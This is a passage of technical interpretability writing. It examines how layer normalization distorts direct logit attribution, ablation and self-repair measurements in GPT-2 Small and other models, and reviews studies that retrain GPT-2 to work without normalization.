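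The direct effect can account for most of a late head's total effect. McDougall and colleagues found this for head 10.7 when they measured its effect on the model's prediction error along different paths. Up to half of the indirect effect passed through head 11.10, which does a similar job. They found only small direct effects for the heads in layers 0 to 8, except head 8.10.

Direct scores can also be too high for an early head. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a GPT-2-style model with four layers. They measured how much of head 0.2's output remained in the residual stream after each step by taking the output's dot product with the stream and dividing by the output's squared length. The result stayed close to 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 in the third layer's attention step. Six of the eight heads there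 wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the output. When the researchers hid head 0.2's output from the value inputs of these heads, 91% of it remained, so the later heads were responding to what head 0.2 had written.

This makes the attribution of head 0.2 misleading. In 30 samples of training text, its contribution to the difference between the top two predictions correlated at −0.70 with that of the erasing heads. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's contribution.

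Janiak and colleagues then looked for prompts on which head 0.2 would seem important. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Attribution gave the head a significant positive contribution to "bottom" over "top". But the contribution remained when they fed the head 300 pieces of unrelated text instead. Since the head raises "bottom" over "top" whatever the prompt, it can't be using the prompt to find the answer. The contributions of the four other heads with the highest scores on that prompt changed greatly with the replaced text, as expected.

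The attributions still add up to the logit in such a case, because the erasing heads receive the matching negative scores, but one head's score is misleading without the others. Removing the head's output from the final stream doesn't fix this, because the negative copy that later heads wrote remains.

This result comes from one head in one small model, so it doesn't show how common erasure is in GPT-2 Small. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant preference for one token cancels out. They also recommend replacing the head's output and rerunning the later layers, which captures indirect effects.

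## What happens to the scale when a head is removed?

An ablation experiment, unlike direct logit attribution or deletion from the final stream, replaces a head's output and reruns the later layers, so every later normalization computes a new scale. The stream is usually shorter without the head, which lowers σ, and dividing by a smaller σ enlarges everything that remains. The logit then falls by less than the head had contributed.

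Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, whatever causes it. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda measure it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, which is its direct logit attribution with a frozen scale. Suppose a head contributed 0.5 to the logit and its replacement contributes nothing, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that normalization causes a sizeable part of self-repair, though they had expected nearly all of it to come from later heads and MLPs changing what they write.

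### Why the stream usually gets shorter

An experimenter can replace a head's output with zero, with its average output, or with its output on another text. How much the stream shrinks depends on this choice and on how the original write lined up with everything else. Suppose the rest of the stream is (20, 0, 0), the head's write has a length of 5, and its output on another text is (0, 0, 5):

| Head's write | Original stream length | After replacement with zero | After replacement with (0, 0, 5) |
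|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | 23.3 | 20.0 (−14%) | 20.6 (−12%) |
| (0, 5, 0) | 20.6 | 20.0 (−3%) | 20.6 (0%) |
| (−3, 4, 0) | 17.5 | 20.0 (+15%) | 20.6 (+18%) |

If we ignore centring, σ changes by the same percentages. Rushing and Nanda suggest that cases like the first row are common because components often write in similar directions. This is especially likely when a head strongly predicts the correct token, since other components are probably predicting it too. We have no reason to expect the head's output on an unrelated text to line up with the stream in the same way.

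The second row shows why zero ablation lowers the scale more reliably. Zero ablation removes the head's output without replacing it, while substituting its output from another text adds a vector of similar length. Using the average output should have an effect between the two, because outputs on different texts partly cancel when averaged.

### The two-term formula

Rushing and Nanda give a formula for the simplest case, in which only the final normalization comes after the head. If σ is the original scale and σ′ the scale after the replacement, the logit changes by

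Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · ΔDE

Here "logit" is the correct token's original logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original scale. The first term is the change that normalization makes to the original logit. It is positive if the scale falls and the logit is positive. The second term is the loss of the head's own contribution, which the new scale also enlarges slightly. If the replacement contributes nothing, the formula gives the deletion effect from the previous section with its sign reversed.

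The first term matters because a logit is usually much larger than one head's share of it. According to Rushing and Nanda, a direct effect above 1 is often significant and one of 4 is rare, while two tokens' logits can differ by 10 or more. If σ/σ′ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.02 · 10 = 0.2 to a difference of 10. If the head had contributed 0.5 to that difference, removing it would lower the difference by only 1.02 · 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.31. Rushing and Nanda also centre the logits, so a shift shared by all tokens doesn't count as self-repair.

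### Measurements in Pythia and GPT-2 Small

The cleanest evidence comes from Pythia-160M, a small open model in which each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel on the same input. Only the final normalization comes after a last-layer head, so any self-repair when that head is removed must come from the scale. Rushing and Nanda ablated one such head, 11.2, on a million tokens and examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

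| Replacement for the head's output | Tokens on which the scale fell |
|---|---|
| Its output on another text | 91% |
| Its average output | 99% |
| Zero | 100% |

They chose this head because it shows the effect well, so the percentages don't describe a typical head. Both the size and the direction of the change matter. Ablating another last-layer head of the same model could shorten the stream by around 5%.

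In GPT-2 Small, zero ablation of head 11.3 changed the scale much more than the other two replacements did, but all three had similar effects for another head in the same layer. Both heads are in the last attention layer, but an MLP follows it, so the scale isn't the only possible source of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda also looked for self-repair by neurons in GPT-2 Small's last MLP. They replaced the output of head 9.11 and measured how the direct effect of each of the 3,072 neurons changed. For about 60% of them, it barely changed. The neurons that compensated most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and they lowered it less after the replacement. For example, if a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3.

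Heads can compensate in the same way. McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers in the name task and measured how all later heads' contributions to the logit difference changed. The name-suppressing heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the compensation, because they had less to suppress without the name movers' prediction.

### Thirty percent of what?

Rushing and Nanda also estimated how much normalization contributes to self-repair across many heads and models. For each head, they subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs from the total self-repair, and attributed the rest to the final scale. They then divided this by the head's original direct effect on each token, limited the result to between 0% and 100%, and averaged it over the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects. The average was around 30% in many layers of most models.

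The calculation that Rushing and Nanda describe supports reading the 30% as a share of the head's direct effect, but elsewhere their paper presents it as a share of the self-repair. If a head's direct effect is 1.0 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.4, the self-repair is 0.6. Thirty percent of the direct effect is then 0.3, or half of the self-repair, while 30% of the self-repair is 0.18.

The figure is also rough. Without the limits, tokens with very small direct effects produced extreme percentages. With the limits, an average of 30% could mean that normalization restores 30% of the direct effect on every token, or that it restores all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. Rushing and Nanda treat the number as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

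### Does rescaling create the backup heads?

The best-known case of self-repair in GPT-2 Small occurs in the name task. Wang and colleagues identified eight backup heads, which contribute little in a normal run but start to copy the correct name when the three name movers are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes in scale could explain this behavior.

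Setting the name movers' outputs to zero reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, although direct logit attribution had attributed 2.52 of the original 2.57 to these heads. Rescaling alone can't explain this, because the scale would have had to fall by a factor of about 40 to turn the remaining 0.05 or so into 2.29. Other heads' outputs must have changed. The eight backup heads' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the remaining 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39. The second group includes heads 10.7 and 11.10, so its increase fits the earlier finding that these heads suppress names less when the name movers are missing.

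Gong and colleagues then developed a method for finding backup heads without knowing them in advance. They ablated each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and recorded the change vₜ in the logit of every token t. They measured the size of each effect as

E(v) = Σₜ pₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

averaged over prompts. Here pₜ is the intact model's probability for token t, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. A head's score is the growth in this effect, meaning its size with the name movers removed minus its size in the intact model.

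The area under the ROC curve (AUC) for the resulting ranking is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5. Ranking heads by their effect in the intact model scored 0.603, and ranking them by growth scored 0.941.

To test the role of normalization, Gong and colleagues recorded σ at every layer normalization in the intact run and reused those values in every ablated run. This raised the AUC to 0.983. Of the 1,064 pairs of one backup head and one other head (8 × 133), the number ordered wrongly fell from about 63 to 18. Also freezing the means that centring subtracts gave a similar AUC, 0.978.

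The backup heads kept 81% of their growth, so rescaling may have added to the backup effect but didn't create it. For the other heads, the average growth fell from about zero to −0.03. Changes in scale had apparently made many of these heads look more important after the removal than they otherwise would have, which made the real backups harder to pick out. The growth score measures changes across the whole vocabulary, so the remaining 19% of the backups' growth isn't the share of the preserved logit difference that normalization supplied.

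A second test held the backup heads' outputs, instead of the scale, at their original values. With the name movers removed and those outputs fixed, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is direct evidence that the changes in the backup heads' outputs support the answer.

### Which replacement should an experimenter use?

Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation, because it changes the stream's length most, or freezing layer normalization during the ablation. Gong and colleagues compared four replacements in GPT-2 Small, and zero ablation was the least accurate way to find the backup heads with either ranking method:

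| Replacement | AUC, effect in the intact model | AUC, growth after removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Average output | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Output from another prompt or position | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random vector with matching averages and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

Zero ablation may give weaker results partly because it changes the scale more. Freezing the scale improved zero ablation's growth ranking to 0.983, slightly better than switching to average outputs did. But setting an output to zero also removes any constant part that later components rely on, and this comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

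Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the usual replacements are different, uncalibrated doses of the same intervention. In models from four families (Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral), they measured how later components such as MLP neurons responded to interventions of different strengths λ. For 68 of 81 directions, the response followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

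The coefficient γ is fixed and affects the model with or without an ablation. On this view, a component that appears to repair damage already had a counterbalancing effect in the normal run. Rushing and Nanda had concluded that self-repair is too noisy to have a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that it has one.

The results from GPT-2 Small are at least consistent with a gradual response. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the backup heads' outputs grew by 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%. Normalization recalculates σ in every run, so it needs no special mechanism for responding to damage. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repair themselves intentionally, but later regarded the part of the repair due to normalization as a side effect of the arithmetic.

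### Freezing the scale in the backward pass

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components from gradients in one backward pass, instead of using a separate run for each. Ordinary gradients include the effect of each component's output on the normalization scale σ, so they understate a component's importance when normalization would partly offset its removal.

The single-logit example from the previous section shows how large this error can be. The logit is 15 and the head's attribution is 0.5. Its write is a fifth as long as the stream and perpendicular to everything else in it. Multiplying the gradient by the write gives an estimate of the head's effect:

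| Method | Head's effect on the logit |
|---|---|
| Gradient with a frozen scale | 0.50 |
| Deletion with a new scale | 0.20 |
| Ordinary gradient | −0.10 |

With a frozen scale, the gradient gives the same answer as direct logit attribution. The ordinary gradient overestimates the compensation because it uses the rate at which the scale starts to fall as the write shrinks. At that rate, removing the whole write would lower the scale by 4%, which gives a compensation of 0.04 · 15 = 0.6 logits and a net effect of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The scale actually drops by only 2%, because the fall slows as the write gets shorter, so the true net effect is positive and the ordinary gradient has the wrong sign.

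In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) leave the forward run unchanged and freeze σ only in the backward pass. Their full method also flattens the attention softmax in the backward pass and halves gradients where the model multiplies two quantities that may depend on the same input.

They tested the method by scoring the input tokens, removing the highest-scoring ones step by step, and measuring the average drop in the model's output as a fraction of its original value. A larger drop is better. The table averages their results over six datasets covering question answering, fact checking, sentiment, and hate speech.

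| Model | Ordinary gradients | Frozen scale only | Full method | Full method without frozen scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Freezing the scale alone improved results in 16 of the 30 model-dataset combinations and worsened them in 13. Removing this change from the full method worsened results in 22. Edin and colleagues conclude that the three changes work mainly in combination. Qwen 2.5 3B was an exception and did better without the frozen scale on five of the six datasets.

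These five models use RMSNorm, so the numbers may not carry over to GPT-2 Small. But freezing the scale alone helped inconsistently, which fits Baroni and colleagues' finding that gradient estimates were no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 Small without layer normalization.

Edin and colleagues tested only the full method on GPT-2 Small, using a benchmark version of the name task. The benchmark keeps circuits of different sizes and measures how much of the logit difference they recover. The full method scored 2.24, compared with 1.20 for ordinary gradients and 2.30 for replacing each connection's activation separately, which is much slower.

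Other attribution methods also hold the scale fixed. *RelP* (2025), a variant of attribution patching, treats it as a constant so that normalization doesn't remove part of the score as the score passes backwards. Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, freezes both the attention patterns and the normalization denominators. For a given prompt, the direct effects between the model's features are then linear, so each active feature's value is the sum of its inputs. The resulting graph, whose units are these features, describes one recorded computation.

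### What a frozen run no longer measures

Freezing the scale during an ablation removes one side effect but introduces another, because the model never receives inputs in training that were normalized with a scale from a different run. In the four-dimensional example from the first section, deleting the token's own vector lowers the scale from 5 to 0.82. Ordinary normalization would still give the next component a vector of length 2, but dividing by the frozen 5 gives it one of length 0.33. Leaving out the gain and shift, GPT-2's normalization would ordinarily produce such a short vector only from an input with almost no variance.

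The effect of freezing on performance is also hard to predict. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models that use RMSNorm. It set four selected coordinates to zero in the inputs to the models' full-attention layers, then measured average accuracy on four tasks that involve extracting information or answering questions.

| Model size | Intact model | Coordinates removed, new scale | Coordinates removed, frozen scale |
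|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 28.9% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 47.1% | 28.9% | 22.3% |

Freezing the scale prevented some of the damage in the smaller model but made it worse in the larger one, where enlarging the remaining coordinates had therefore helped on balance. This intervention removed coordinates rather than heads, but removing a head raises the same choice between freezing the scale and recomputing it. To find out what the model would output without a component, an experimenter has to let the model recompute the scale. Freezing it is more useful for finding out which other components changed their outputs.

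The choice may often matter little for finding circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate may not change which ones belong in the circuit. Components near the cutoff are easier to misclassify, because self-repair varies between heads and can determine whether the experimenter includes them.

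## Can GPT-2 Small run without the division by the scale?

Freezing σ during an analysis makes the run differ from what the model really does, because the model itself still recomputes σ. Retraining the model to work without recomputing σ removes this difference. Heimersheim did this for GPT-2 Small in 2024, and Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2 in 2025. The retrained Small model predicts text slightly worse than the original, but its error in direct logit attribution is zero instead of 49%.

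### Replacing σ with a constant

Both studies replace each layer normalization with

γ ⊙ (x − m(x)) / σ̄ + β

where σ̄ is an average scale that no longer depends on the text. The whole operation is then affine, so an analyst can fold all of it into the next weight matrix.

The researchers made the replacements one at a time while fine-tuning the model on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They split the normalization before each attention layer into one for queries and keys and one for values, which turns Small's 25 normalizations into 37. The value path is more sensitive to a fixed scale, possibly because the softmax keeps attention weights between 0 and 1 however wrong the scores are, whereas a source vector that reaches the value matrix three times too long adds a term three times too long to the head's output.

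Baroni and colleagues used this schedule for GPT-2 Small:

| Fine-tuning steps | Normalizations replaced | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20–42 | 12 before the MLPs | 2 steps |
| 44–66 | 12 for queries and keys | 2 steps |
| 68–101 | 12 for values | 3 steps |
| 104 | The final one | – |
| 105–300 | None (fine-tuning continues) | – |

Each step used 524,288 tokens, so the run used about 157 million tokens in total. It took 1.5 hours on one GPU. Heimersheim's best model used 1,200 steps and about 590 million tokens.

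Heimersheim had calculated the constants before fine-tuning began. Each replacement alters the stream that later normalizations receive, so those constants went out of date. Baroni and colleagues instead measured the average scale in every batch and fixed σ̄ at the moment of replacement. They also added a term to the training loss that pushes the scales at different positions together:

λ · average of (σ − σ̂)²

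Here σ is the scale just before the final normalization, and σ̂ is its average over all positions except first positions and end-of-text tokens. For GPT-2 Small, λ was 0.1. If 1,023 positions have a scale of 10 and the first has a scale of 40, the term adds 0.1 · 30² / 1,024 ≈ 0.09 to the loss. Shortening the vector at the first position can remove nearly all of that.

The extra term served the same purpose as the separate constant that Heimersheim had used for the first position. Baroni and colleagues later found a bug in the 2024 code that kept this constant from being applied correctly. Fixing the bug made the replacements go more smoothly, but removing the constant at the end nearly always ruined the model. The 2025 models use one constant for all positions, so they are better evidence than the 2024 model that GPT-2 can do without separate scaling at the first position.

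### Why replacing every σ at once fails

When Heimersheim fixed all the scales at once, the loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, even with further training. Guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary would give a much lower loss, ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8.

Ordinary normalization corrects errors in length. If a stream vector is 10% too long, the next component still receives a vector of the usual length and writes the usual amount, so the error becomes a smaller share of the stream. With a fixed divisor, the component receives an input that is 10% too large. If it is an attention head, its queries and keys may both be 10% too large, which makes their dot products 21% too large and sharpens the softmax. The head's write is then also wrong, and the next component receives it uncorrected. At the first position, where the vector can be about ten times as long as elsewhere,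 the errors are very large from the start.

Replacing one σ at a time leaves the other normalizations to absorb such errors while the weights adapt. Fine-tuning still sometimes failed, most often because gradients exploded while the value normalizations were being replaced. Baroni and colleagues believe the cause was a mismatch between the fixed σ̄ and the actual scale.

It is the suddenness that does the damage, and replacing all the scales together can work if the change is gradual. Heimersheim had suggested a gradual version, and Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, built one. Their replacement blends the two operations:

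β + g · γ ⊙ (x − m(x)) / σ(x) + (1 − g) · c · γ̃ ⊙ (x − m(x))

The gate g is the same in every layer. The constant c is fitted to the recorded activations, and γ̃ starts as a copy of the gain γ. In GPT-2 Small, g falls smoothly from 1 to 0 between steps 25 and 100. For a position with σ = 20 in a layer where c = 0.1, the multiplier starts at 1/20 = 0.05, reaches 0.075 when g is one half and ends at 0.1. The weights therefore have 75 steps to adapt to a change that would otherwise happen all at once.

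### What it costs

The standard measure is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The control is again the copy fine-tuned for 300 steps with its normalization intact. The filtered Pile leaves out texts with tokens that don't occur in OpenWebText.

| GPT-2 Small | OpenWebText | The Pile | Filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.101 | 2.845 | 2.790 |
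| Control | 3.013 | 2.851 | 2.811 |
| No normalization, one at a time | 3.080 | 2.885 | 2.876 |
| No normalization, gradual gate | 3.069 | 2.833 | 2.842 |

On the filtered Pile, the one-at-a-time model's loss is 0.086 higher than the original's. About a quarter of that comes from the fine-tuning, since the control also got worse. The remaining 0.065 means the model gives the correct token about 6% less probability than the control does, on geometric average. On OpenWebText, the model has a lower loss than the original, but only because it has trained on that data and the original has not.

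Heimersheim used a rough scaling-law estimate to compare a similar loss of 0.05 to having 93 million parameters instead of 117 million at the same training budget. He also tested his best model on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible of four continuations. It scored 29.5%, against 30.0% for the fine-tuned control, but guessing would score 25%, so a model of this size has little room to score lower.

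Baroni and colleagues expected longer fine-tuning to close the gap, but it stayed about the same, and they concluded that normalization gives a small, lasting benefit. The results with the gradual gate suggest that some of the gap comes from how normalization is removed. After the same number of steps, Kanavalau and colleagues got within 0.030 of the control on the filtered Pile, less than half the earlier gap. On OpenWebText, however, the gap shrank only from 0.067 to 0.056. In GPT-2 Large, their model without normalization scored 2.481 on the filtered Pile, slightly better than the control's 2.507.

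### What changed inside

Without normalization, the first position's vector loses its extreme length in the other sizes of GPT-2 as well as in Medium. Its length normally jumps in layer 2 in Small and between layers 7 and 13 in XL, then falls in the last layers, but without normalization it stays close to the length of the other positions' vectors. The extra loss term encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without the term. With a fixed divisor, a vector ten times too long would still be ten times too long when it reached each component that reads it, so training favors a shorter vector even without the term.

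The attention sink mostly remained. In GPT-2 Medium, the share of heads that attend heavily to the first token fell only from 55% to 45%.

A third change affects neurons in the last MLP that regulate confidence. They write large vectors in directions that the unembedding barely reads. These vectors hardly favour any token, but they lengthen the residual stream vector, which raises σ and shrinks all the logits together. If such a neuron raises σ from 10 to 12.5, a logit difference of 3 becomes 2.4, and the odds between the two tokens fall from 20:1 to 11:1. With a fixed σ̄, the same write has almost no effect on the logits.

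Baroni and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium by replacing the activations of the three strongest confidence neurons, one neuron at a time, with their averages over 1,000 sequences. Each replacement raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without normalization, although the same three neurons still met the criteria for confidence neurons there. The effect was also much weaker in the control, which still has its normalization, and the researchers have no good explanation for that.

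The models without normalization are also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but gives its interval as 0.018 to 0.020.) The idle confidence neurons can explain part of this, but Baroni and colleagues think the increase is too large for them to be the only cause.

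The analysis by Kanavalau and colleagues points to another candidate. Without a final normalization, a model can make its predictions more confident just by lengthening the last stream vector. If every logit z grows by a small fraction ε, the loss changes by

ε · (Σₜ pₜ zₜ − z of the correct token)

The sum is the average logit, weighted by the predicted probabilities. When the correct token has the highest logit, the bracket is negative and a longer vector lowers the loss. With only two tokens, for example, doubling a logit difference of 2 raises the correct token's probability from 88% to 98%. Final normalization prevents this by cancelling any change in length. The extra loss term of Baroni and colleagues doesn't fully replace the normalization, because its target is the average of the current batch and all the scales can grow together. Kanavalau and colleagues instead fix the target at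 a number measured before the gate starts to close.

An unbounded scale can cause extreme losses, as it did in GPT-2 XL. Without normalization, the model's median loss on the Pile was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, but its mean loss was 130. Three texts out of 10,000 caused the high mean. In each of them, a line break was followed by a character that the fine-tuning data lacked, such as a tab or a form feed, and the loss on later tokens reached as much as 5 million. Ordinary normalization makes this impossible because it fixes the vector's length before the gain, which bounds every logit. Models without normalization don't always fail this way, and the XL model made with the gradual gate had a mean loss of 2.65 on the Pile.

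### Attribution patching did not improve

Removing normalization had seemed likely to make attribution patching more accurate, because the method's gradient estimates are exact only if the output changes linearly with the patched activation.

Baroni and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with 480 prompts from the name task. They patched the stream vector before each block, where the estimates are known to be poor, and compared the estimated effects with the true effects in the original, the control and the model without normalization. For each layer, they summed the errors over all token positions and subtracted the altered model's total from the control's. The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers, so the estimates got no better and, if anything, very slightly worse.

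The altered model still contains the softmax, the multiplication of queries by keys and the MLPs' activation functions, which are the most likely sources of the error. However, the test is narrow. Patching the whole stream is a large change, so any linear estimate of its effect will be poor. The prompts also have the same length and structure, so σ may differ little between them, in which case normalization would cause little error. Removing the division could still improve estimates for single heads or for pairs of less similar texts.

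### Beyond GPT-2

In 2025, Baroni and colleagues concluded that layer normalization can't play a substantial role in language modelling. The 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that it isn't essential for comparable performance in the models tested, which is all the evidence supports. The team began work on Pythia but ran out of time, and the conference slides still list removing layer normalization from other models as an open question, along with the causes of overconfidence and of failed runs.

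Kanavalau and colleagues also used their gate while training small models (1 to 30 million parameters) from scratch on children's stories. The models lost about 0.8–1.8% when the gate removed every normalization. *DaMN* (Ryabykin, Zhelavskaya and colleagues, 2026) deletes normalization layers from image models and measures the savings in time and energy.

Another approach replaces normalization with a bounded curve, γ tanh(αx) + β, before training. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) found that the effect depends on the amount of training data. In models the size of GPT-2 Small, the swap lowered validation loss by 9.6% with 1 million training tokens and raised it by 12.8% with 118 million. Two of six Llama-style runs failed to learn. This approach is less useful for attribution because tanh is itself nonlinear and an analyst can't fold it into the weights.

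### Can the altered model stand in for the original?

Heimersheim proposed that interpretability researchers study the altered model instead of GPT-2 Small. This makes sense if the goal is to understand some capable language model completely, since GPT-2 is only a convenient example. He left open whether findings about the altered model also hold for the original GPT-2 Small.

There are some signs that the altered model works like the original. The fine-tuning was short, and attribution patching gave very similar results across the layers of all three models, which suggests that they handle the name task in much the same way. But findings that depend on the length of a vector may not apply to the original. A study of attention sinks or confidence in the altered model would describe mechanisms that the original doesn't share.

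Heimersheim also argues that, because the model adapts so easily, the common practice of freezing σ probably doesn't hide important behaviour. This support is weaker than it may seem, because an analyst who freezes σ uses the value from the run being analysed, while the altered model uses one constant for every text and has weights adjusted to that constant. Exact attributions for the altered model don't make attributions for the original any more accurate.

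A researcher who finds an important head in the altered model can check the finding by replacing that head's output in the original model. Running the same test on the control helps separate the effect of removing normalization from the effect of the extra training. For example, the confidence neurons had already lost much of their influence in the control, so a researcher comparing only the original and altered models would have attributed the whole change to the missing normalization.
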